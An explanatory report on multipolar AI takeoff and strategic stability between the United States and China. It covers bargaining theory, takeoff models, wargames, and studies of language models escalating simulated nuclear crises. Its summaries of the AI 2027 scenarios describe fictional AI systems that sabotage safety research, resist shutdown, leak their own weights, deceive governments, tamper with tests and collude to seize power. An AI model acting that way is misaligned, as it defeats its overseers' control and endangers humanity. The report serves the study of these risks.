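# Multipolar AI Takeoff and Strategic Stability Between Rival AI Powers

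## What takeoff, multipolarity and strategic stability mean

A multipolar AI takeoff is a transition to AI far beyond human level in which several actors hold comparable AI power, instead of one actor being far ahead. Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build up arms. The two concepts are connected because the leading AI countries, the United States and China, are also nuclear powers, and each may come to believe that the other is about to become unbeatable. The vocabulary comes partly from philosophers and forecasters who write about AI, and partly from Cold War strategists and the political scientists who came after them.

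### The vocabulary of AI forecasting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. The US government uses "super intelligence" (two words) more loosely, to mean advanced AI in general.

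Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field many of its terms, sorted takeoffs by length. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Other writers use "slow" for much faster takeoffs. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, describes a slow takeoff in which the economy might grow by 10 to 30 per cent a year before accelerating further.

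What could make a takeoff fast is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, and so on. Bostrom put the mechanism as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve for a given amount of effort. While humans do the research, optimisation power grows about as fast as laboratories can hire people and buy machines. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work begins to drive most of its further improvement, and each gain in intelligence then adds to the effort behind the next one. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays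 constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, intelligence grows at a steady rate. The feedback loop alone therefore does not guarantee an explosion. *Superintelligence 6* expresses doubt about Bostrom's case that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely.

The effects could extend beyond AI research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply grows roughly 25-fold a year. If AI effort keeps growing at that rate until it matches human effort, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

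Rivals go through takeoff at different times. The lead is how many months the follower is behind, and the gap is the ratio of the two sides' capabilities at one moment. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds overwhelming AI power and multipolar if several hold comparable power. The extreme unipolar case is what Bostrom calls a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces his definition of it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

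The path to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder achieve "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a demanding test for this: the holder must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. The power to destroy the world would not be enough, since domination may also require safety from every existing or future attack, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. Superintelligence might not be enough either. Bostrom thinks an intelligence explosion would probably bring a decisive strategic advantage, but *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that rivals whose AI is only a little less intelligent might still be able to resist.

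Writers on national security have their own, usually weaker, versions of Bostrom's concept. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a "decisive military advantage" that a state with ASI would have over states without it. It adds that this advantage is relative, so if ASI raised capabilities only gradually, other states could build their own and keep rough parity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "strategic monopoly" for power that would leave the fate of rivals subject to one state's will, which is close to Bostrom's meaning. A state could have a decisive military advantage in a particular war without being close to world domination, but arguments about AI races often conflate the two.

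### States, companies and AI systems

Whether a world is multipolar depends on what counts as a pole. Suppose one country has four leading AI companies, each running a million copies of its best model, and no other country comes close. This world is unipolar if the poles are states, but has four poles if they are companies. If the poles are AI systems, the number depends on whether the copies act together and whether anyone still controls them.

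Much of the older literature is about AI systems. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, and they model the answer with three lengths of time: the time that the first system needs to prepare an attack (AT), the time that the second needs to prepare a defence (DT), and the lag between them (LT). The outcome is unipolar if

AT < LT + DT

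If the attack time is 30 days, the defence time 10 and the lag 15, the second system is ready on day 25 and survives. If the lag is 25 days, it is not ready until day 35, which is too late. The model assumes that the front-runner attacks as soon as it can and that bargaining cannot avert the conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein state these assumptions, which may suit power-seeking software but, when applied to governments, leave out most of what diplomats and strategists do.

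Companies or AI systems could also become more powerful than states. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers expect that whichever state or non-state actor first reaches superintelligence will be able to take over the world. If a state did so, it would replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but if the superintelligence escaped human control, it might end up at the top itself.

Strategic stability between rival AI powers chiefly concerns states, above all the United States and China. From here on, "multipolar" refers to states unless otherwise specified. Companies matter because they build most of the technology and may share it, sell it or have it stolen. Middle powers are states with substantial economic or technical strength but no frontier AI programme comparable to those of the United States and China.

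### The vocabulary of strategic studies

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. One consequence is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make its rival less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet threatened every other state with a coast, colonies or overseas trade, almost regardless of British intentions.

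Jervis holds that the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not, drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive such a mistake can wait and see, but one that cannot must act on early and ambiguous signs. His example is the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Jervis adds that the dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one.

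The economist Thomas Schelling is usually considered the father of strategic stability, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines what his idea can offer America and China now. *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin, starts from the premise that potential enemies share an interest in how their forces are arranged, and it calls for reciprocation and cooperation "even between potential enemies" (quoted in Jervis, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*). Proponents of strategic stability never agreed on a definition, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a Washington think tank. In the narrowest common usage it identifies, the term means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability). This report uses that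 definition without the word "nuclear".

Crisis stability can fail even when both sides want peace. If whoever shoots first is likely to win, each side has a reason to shoot first, and knowing that the other has the same reason gives it a further reason to hurry. To keep this pressure from escalating, both sides need a strong disincentive to attack that persists even when they are provoked. Hermann, who wrote on Soviet–American relations, observes that a disincentive may come from denial, when the attack would fail, or from reprisal, when the attack would succeed but the attacker would suffer for it.

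Nuclear stability rests mainly on the threat of retaliation. A second-strike capability consists of forces that can survive a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return, such as missiles on submarines that the attacker cannot find. When both sides have one, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each can destroy the other even after being attacked. By this logic, a weapon that can hit only cities is more stabilising than one that can hit missile silos, because it gives neither side a reason to strike first. Whether AI has any equivalent of the hidden submarine is an open question.

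Strategists separate two motives for attacking first. A preemptive attack forestalls a strike that the attacker believes is imminent, as when an air force bombs enemy aircraft that are being fueled for a raid. A preventive attack forestalls a future shift in power, as when an air force bombs a factory that will produce better enemy aircraft in two years. Preemption makes sense only if there is an advantage to striking first, while prevention requires only a forecast that power will shift toward the rival.

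None of this yet explains why states fight rather than settle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) opens with the puzzle that wars are costly but still recur, and argues that neither anarchy nor the security dilemma is enough to explain it. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, that the stronger has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and that war would cost each of them 10. The stronger state can expect 70 from fighting and the weaker 10, so any division that gives the stronger between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than war. Rational states should find such a division unless something prevents them.

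One obstacle is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has reason to bluff. The other main obstacle here is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit power it expects to gain later. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, underlies preventive war, preemptive attack and fights over territory that affects future bargaining power.

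### A state that expects to be outmatched in a year

A fast takeoff might bring just such a large and rapid shift in power, which connects the vocabulary of takeoff with that of strategic stability. Suppose the prize is still 100 and the costs of war are the same, but the two states are evenly matched today. Intelligence analysts tell one government that its rival will have superintelligence within a year and will then be unbeatable. A war now is worth 40 to each side, so both would prefer a permanent settlement that gave 45 to the threatened state and 55 to its rival. But in a year the rival could take everything, and no agreement it signs today will prevent that. The rival could make up for a small expected shift with concessions now, but it can hardly make up for the loss of everything.

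The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI competition and finds a significant risk of what it calls "pre-emptive" war as one state nears ASI. By the usual definitions, most of that risk is of preventive war, because the threatened state fears a future shift in the balance of power rather than an imminent attack.

Two of the government's four choices are to race and to strike. Racing helps only if the government can close the lead within the year, and it gives the rival a reason to hurry as well. A strike could be anything from covert sabotage to open war. Open war against a nuclear-armed rival may be suicidal, so the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on means short of it. MAIM is a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to a state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

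The lagging power can bargain, but it needs terms that will still bind its rival after the year is up, or that prevent the shift in power altogether. A bare promise from the leader does neither. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for an agreement on non-proliferation and safety. China would then have to rely on American goodwill, because the United States would no longer need to keep its promises.

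A government can also submit and hope for tolerable treatment. Jervis observes that losing sovereignty does less harm when the two states have compatible ideologies or a common culture, or when the losing side's citizens expect to gain economically. A government may also submit without choosing to. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, will likely dismiss it as science fiction. A government that ignores the warning for a year has submitted by default if the warning was right.

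The one-year period in the example is arbitrary, and a shorter one would hurt bargaining more than the rest, because treaties take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times faster. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he believed the Americans would have taken a quite different and far riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

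## How written scenarios and exercises with several AI powers unfold

*AI 2027*, the best-known story of an AI race, puts China in much the same position as a government that expects to be outmatched within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose team includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published it in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month until AI systems become far more capable than the people who built them. The team drew on trend extrapolation, expert feedback and wargames and aimed for predictive accuracy, although it describes the story as one of many possible futures. It expects the race to superintelligence to end in war, a deal or "effective surrender".

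### The vote on Agent-4

In AI 2027, China's main handicap is a shortage of chips. By August 2027 it has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while American companies have 70 per cent, including 20 per cent at OpenBrain, the leading company. Chinese spies stole OpenBrain's Agent-2 model earlier in the year, but DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is still two months behind. DeepCent's AI speeds up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain's. In Beijing, doves want to try another theft and hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. Chinese diplomats sound out Washington about arms control but make no progress. American officials also consider a treaty, but they would rather extend their lead, and they ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

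In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A two-month lead now equals about nine years of progress at the old pace, so OpenBrain's leaders think that even a short pause could hand control of the future to China.

Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. It seems to be undermining safety research so that it can shape its own successor. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo in October, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the model. The story's two endings diverge at this vote, which is 6–4 for continued use in one and 6–4 against it in the other.

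### The race ending

If the committee votes to carry on, Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The Chinese leader now fears that America could easily bring down his government, and his own safety researchers have made him afraid of the AI systems themselves. He offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that America shouldn't stop while it is winning, and he refuses the offer. As in the bargaining example in the previous section, a state that expects to have everything within months has little reason to accept a part of it now.

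The two AI systems reach an agreement long before the two governments do. DeepCent-2, China's model in early 2028, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do if it had the chance. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and each gets factories, robots and a growing role in the armed forces. By 2029 both countries have many new weapons, and the AI systems propose a peace deal. America and China will replace their existing models with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, and international monitors will watch the replacement. Consensus-1 is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it serves the two systems that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost all of humanity with biological weapons.

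In this ending, America and China get through the arms race without going to war and sign a verified treaty, but the treaty leads to the catastrophe. The scenario assumes that OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the signs of misalignment but leave the underlying problem. If Agent-5 had been loyal to its makers, the same refusal to bargain might have led to American dominance, or to a Chinese attack to prevent it.

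### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, brings in outside researchers, catches the model lying and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is planning, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December DeepCent has caught up. Meanwhile, the President has used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives him powers over private industry, to close the five trailing American projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which now has half of the world's total, five times China's share.

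China's models now match America's, but China has fewer chips. Because AI systems do all the research on both sides, the side with more chips will pull ahead. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent, and later by 40 per cent. Beijing wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, and both countries have already worked on technology to verify an agreement. The talks produce no agreement because neither government wants to be seen giving in or believes that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty.

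In February 2028 a later American model, Safer-3, sets out three strategies for the President: hold back and let China overtake, race until America can crush China, or make a deal. He chooses to race, reasoning that China might not fight and that if it does, there will probably be time for a deal before the war turns nuclear. At a summit in June, the Americans say that China's DeepCent-2 is misaligned and that they can prove it if the Chinese let them examine it. The Chinese suspect a ruse, but they run a series of American-designed tests on their own machines, using older models, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is safe. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 has tampered with the tests, and the talks go no further.

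In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4, the American superintelligence, with an offer, without the Chinese government's knowledge. It admits that it does not care about China and asks what it would get for cooperating. Safer-4 offers a minority share of the resources of space. For a few per cent more, DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet. The two systems then draft a public treaty that gives both countries most of what they want. Consensus-1, running on new chips that can run nothing else, will enforce the treaty and, secretly, the private bargain. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

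This arrangement addresses the commitment problem by having America and China replace their chips in step, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. Once most chips on both sides run a system built to uphold the treaty, a government that wanted to attack would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. But China has to trust the negotiator that designs the system, and that negotiator has already betrayed China.

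The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on Safer-4 being loyal and DeepCent-2 being disloyal. If both were loyal, DeepCent-2 would make no secret offer, and the two governments would be left with the disagreement that wrecked their summit. The ending produces a form of American dominance, since the committee that controls Safer-4 holds power over the fate of humanity. In the scenario, the committee uses that power largely for the good of the world.

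### More companies, and an AI that resists shutdown

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel from the AI Futures Project, reruns the story with two main changes. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists its makers' attempts to shut it down. Smaller changes make alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. The dates stay the same, because making too many changes at once would make their effects hard to separate. The author thinks much of the story would happen similarly in 2030 or 2035, since it depends more on how fast takeoff is than on when it begins.

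Competition leads the companies to release powerful models sooner. One, from NeuroMorph, removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The public and the government become aware of the dangers of AI months before the leak about Agent-4. In September, Agent-4 predicts that OpenBrain may soon discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's own model, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and the two models merge their operations and become dependent on each other. In America, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other's alignment. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House decides Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and shuts it down, but by then China has taken the lead.

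Agent-4 has kept copies of itself outside DeepCent, and in November it publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computers can run it. It also offers leaders in several dozen countries help in resisting the United States. Washington threatens to punish governments that accept and sets aside 15 per cent of American AI computing power for those that submit to inspections. More than a dozen countries, among them Russia, Iran, Brazil and India, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4. On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

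American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 talks them out of it, arguing that Agent-4 and Deep-2 (the upgraded Deep-1) are behind many of these threats and do not fear retaliation as people do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and most of that depended on turning humans against each other. When no wider war breaks out, they offer Elara-3 a settlement. Deep-2 would get 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 25 per cent, while Elara-3 would keep the Earth and the other 25 per cent of space for America and its allies.

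The side that would probably lose a war thus gets three-quarters of space. Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid the many deaths a war would cause, and because it would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. In the bargaining model from the previous section, the side with higher costs of war is likewise willing to settle for less.

The public part of the settlement is a halt to AI development. The signatories shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2028 and rely on their intelligence agencies to keep the undeclared share below 5 per cent. During that year, factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the halt. In the decades that follow, the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian regimes fall after their own AI systems betray them, and countries join a world government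 led by the United States.

This ending depends on Elara-3 being aligned and on the treaty surviving its first months. The author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and finds it hard to say whether the treaty is more likely to hold or collapse into a world war. The author chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out.

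Both AI Futures works end with a treaty that a jointly built AI enforces. The second work's author first tried an ending without this AI, called Consensus-1, but ran into problems and borrowed the idea from *AI 2027*. He does not know whether the similarity reflects a lack of imagination or something about the world.

### Odds of dominance, balance and catastrophe

The AI Futures scenarios describe paths without probabilities for their endings. In 2026, one forecaster assigned probabilities to three broad outcomes: a single nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future, no nation gains one before the end of the century, and humanity loses control or dies out.

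The forecaster thinks that the leading project has a two-thirds chance of trying for dominance, and that such an attempt has a one-quarter chance of avoiding catastrophe, because the rush leaves little room for safety work. Otherwise the project will aim for a multipolar outcome, which has a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe. The results are:

dominance: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 per cent

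balance: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 per cent

catastrophe: the remaining 7/12, or about 58 per cent

Attempts at dominance account for six-sevenths of the probability of catastrophe. But the inputs are one person's judgment, and the order of the first two outcomes is sensitive to them. If both kinds of attempt had a 50 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the probability of dominance would be 33 per cent and that of balance 17 per cent.

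Secrecy matters more in this forecaster's stories than in the AI Futures scenarios. In one story, a nuclear power builds superintelligence before its rivals know about it and can then make any demand it likes. In another, the rivals find out but settle for token concessions, and the leader uses the extra months to finish building superintelligence. As a precedent for such a delay, the forecaster cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, where two years passed between a defector's revelations and foreign inspections. The stories that end in a balance of power depend on rivals finding out in time and taking the danger seriously. The rivals may then force the leader into a multinational project, or threats of sabotage may keep every state at a similar level until they all sign a treaty.

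### Parity as a route to agreement

*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, is more hopeful about rivalry. It welcomes China's having nearly caught up with the United States, arguing that parity is probably a precondition for governing AI. It draws an analogy with nuclear weapons, which a state used in war only when no other state had them. Once the Soviet Union had achieved parity, mutual assured destruction prevented their use, and the two superpowers went on to build a system of treaties and inspections.

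African Futures and Innovation puts the American lead at seven months, or 2.7 per cent in model performance, and calls this essentially parity. The AI Futures sequel calls a Chinese lag of just over six months "a lifetime in the AI world". Both descriptions can be right, because how much a lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff. A fast takeoff could therefore end today's parity even if China's lag stayed the same length.

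The nuclear history also doesn't fully fit the analogy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, was founded in 1957, when the Soviet arsenal was still much smaller than the American one. African Futures and Innovation concedes that governments may act only after a major AI crisis, when it may be too late.

World@War, one of the programme's four scenarios for the period to 2050, begins with a series of conflicts in the Middle East or elsewhere and ends with wars that AI systems wage in cyberspace. China benefits most. Its economy is 60 per cent larger than America's by 2050, compared with 22 per cent in the programme's business-as-usual forecast, and the American alliance system does not survive. The programme admits that the scenario does not properly account for AI systems outside human control, which are the main danger in the AI Futures stories.

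### The end states compared

| Scenario | Contenders | Takeoff | Lead | What causes or prevents war | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | United States and China, then their AI systems | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | United States ahead by two to three months | The AI systems collude and arrange a peace | A deal between AI systems, then catastrophe |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | United States and China, then their AI systems | Superintelligence by April 2028 | United States loses its lead, then slowly regains it | The AI systems agree on a treaty and a secret bargain | A deal that leaves an American committee dominant |
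| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Three American companies, China, a dozen or more states that run Agent-4 | Months, from 2027 | China briefly overtakes the United States | Iran strikes a data centre; American restraint and a settlement stop the escalation | An agreed halt, then American dominance on Earth and a division of space |
| The forecaster's secret project | Nuclear-armed states | Not fixed | Large and hidden | Rivals find out too late | Dominance |
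| The forecaster's standoff | Nuclear-armed states | Not fixed | Small | Threats of sabotage keep states level | A standoff, then a treaty |
| African Futures and Innovation, parity argument | United States and China | Not specified | About seven months, treated as parity | Mutual fear prevents war | Agreed governance, perhaps only after a crisis |
| African Futures and Innovation, World@War | United States and China, with regional conflicts | Not specified | Not specified | Regional conflicts follow one another | Chinese dominance |

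The AI Futures endings differ mainly in which AI systems are loyal to their makers. The forecaster's endings depend on when rivals find out and how they respond. The parity argument depends on whether a seven-month lead is small. A reader who doubts one of these assumptions has good reason to doubt the ending that depends on it, even if the steps leading to it are plausible.

A scenario can show that a path is coherent, with each step giving the actors a reason to take the next. It can also raise a possibility that experts have overlooked. Kokotajlo says that, before he read the sequel, he had not carefully considered what would happen if China stole a misaligned American model and that model allied with a misaligned Chinese one. He also concedes a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 accepts its shutdown without resisting.

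A scenario cannot show how likely its outcome is. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Adding detail makes it more vivid but less likely. Comparing the number of published scenarios that end in war with the number that end in a deal also does little to show how likely each outcome is, because authors borrow from each other and avoid endings that are hard to write.

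### Games with human players

In a written scenario the author decides what every government does, but in a game those decisions are made by players who want to win. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy moves and divides its research effort without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together. The game tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. A team can win, but under some conditions everyone loses.

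A game usually had 8 to 12 players, but the five games at conferences had 20 to 60. The other 38 were for existing groups such as university courses, think tanks, student societies, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Teams often reach the game's most advanced level of AI at the same time, which favours a multipolar outcome, but the period before that is frequently dangerous. American companies side with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese government, and the losing bloc often resorts to military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of models or algorithms is among the most common events in all games, as it is in the AI Futures stories. Fighting over Taiwan is also common but does not usually decide the outcome. Disruptions to chip supplies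 slow AI progress without stopping it and make the situation less stable.

In the games, good outcomes almost always require cooperation between teams that have strong incentives to compete, and cooperation usually takes intervention from the top, such as a government takeover of the companies. Even after teams agree to slow down and concentrate on safety, deception is common and trust is hard to establish. Running the games made the facilitators more worried about direct military conflict and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of Western states. They now think that good outcomes often require rivals to guarantee each other's autonomy and values before highly advanced AI exists.

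Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that these findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper. The facilitators had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and their "often" and "generally" are impressions, not counts. Many players came from circles already concerned about AI risk and may see danger in a race, or value in a treaty, sooner than a cabinet would. The simultaneous finishes could also be partly due to the rules, since all teams advance through the same technology tree. The games are better evidence on how deals fail, because deception and mistrust kept recurring even though most of the players knew the subject and the rules made it possible for everyone to lose together.

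The AI Futures Project runs its own tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo says that sudden geopolitical upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens "quite often" in them, which is why he takes the sequel seriously despite his doubts about its pace. He doesn't give a number of games. Wargames also helped shape *AI 2027*, so the exercises are not an independent check on the scenarios.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

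In the AI Futures stories, governments increasingly follow the advice of their AI systems, and whether war breaks out comes to depend on that advice. In an early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

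Those studies mostly asked for single decisions or used simple pay-offs. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in longer crises, with each model leading a fictional nuclear superpower. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, without the opponent knowing it was an accident.

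At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

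The last column represents only three events, one for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war, but in both GPT-5.2 cases an accident turned a less extreme nuclear action into all-out war.

Nuclear threats and strikes usually did not make the other side back down. Opponents reduced their own level of escalation after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none did so in the entire tournament. Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The structure of the game may also have contributed, since every game had a winner and a player that gave ground came closer to losing.

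Credible threats did not guarantee restraint either, since stability between two credible opponents depends on what each is willing to do. Claude and GPT-5.2 both had a reputation for doing what they said, but when Claude played itself, the game went nuclear on turn 4 and ended by turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

Payne describes the crises as deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The games contain no takeoff, and AI companies have since released newer models. The high rates of nuclear use are therefore weak evidence of what a government would do. Some of the reasoning also came from the prompts. In every game about a rising and a declining power, players argued for acting before the balance shifted, which is the classic case for preventive war, but their instructions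 had told them that the opportunity might not come again.

The deadline results bear more closely on an AI race, because a state that expects its rival to have superintelligence by a certain date also faces a deadline after which restraint means defeat. Nine of the games were open-ended and twelve had a time limit. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in the open-ended games and lost all of them. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of the time, often against opponents that had learned to expect restraint. On Payne's scale, where nuclear signalling starts at 125 and all-out war is 1,000, its median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with a time limit also had different stories. Running the same crisis with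 the same players, with and without a time limit, would isolate the effect of the deadline.

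## The view that one power will pull decisively ahead

In Payne's games the instructions set the deadline, but in a real race each government would set its own by forecasting when its rival will become unbeatable. Several writers have argued that such a forecast could be right, because a head start of a few months could grow during takeoff into a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win such an advantage before China does, while Daniel Kokotajlo has mainly feared that a misaligned AI in the leading project would end up in charge.

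### The lead and the length of takeoff

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the leader's head start with the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days or weeks and the leader is months ahead, the leader finishes before the next project begins, and for a while it has the only superintelligence. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time, and none gets far enough ahead to dominate.

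To estimate a typical lead, Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The loser trailed by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellite launches, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. All six leads are longer than a takeoff of days and shorter than one of decades. If takeoff lasted a year, three of the six leads would be long enough for the leader to finish before its rival started. This fits Bostrom's view that a takeoff of moderate length might or might not give one power a decisive lead.

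A follower may lose even if it starts its takeoff before the leader finishes. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. For at least three months, the leader has a superintelligence while the follower has a system whose improvement still depends mostly on human researchers.

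The usual objection is that technology spreads. Imitators can skip the work of discovery, and Bostrom compares the leader to a cyclist who rides into a headwind and shelters those behind. But a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a laggard may likewise be unable to use advances it no longer understands. An AI system also has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

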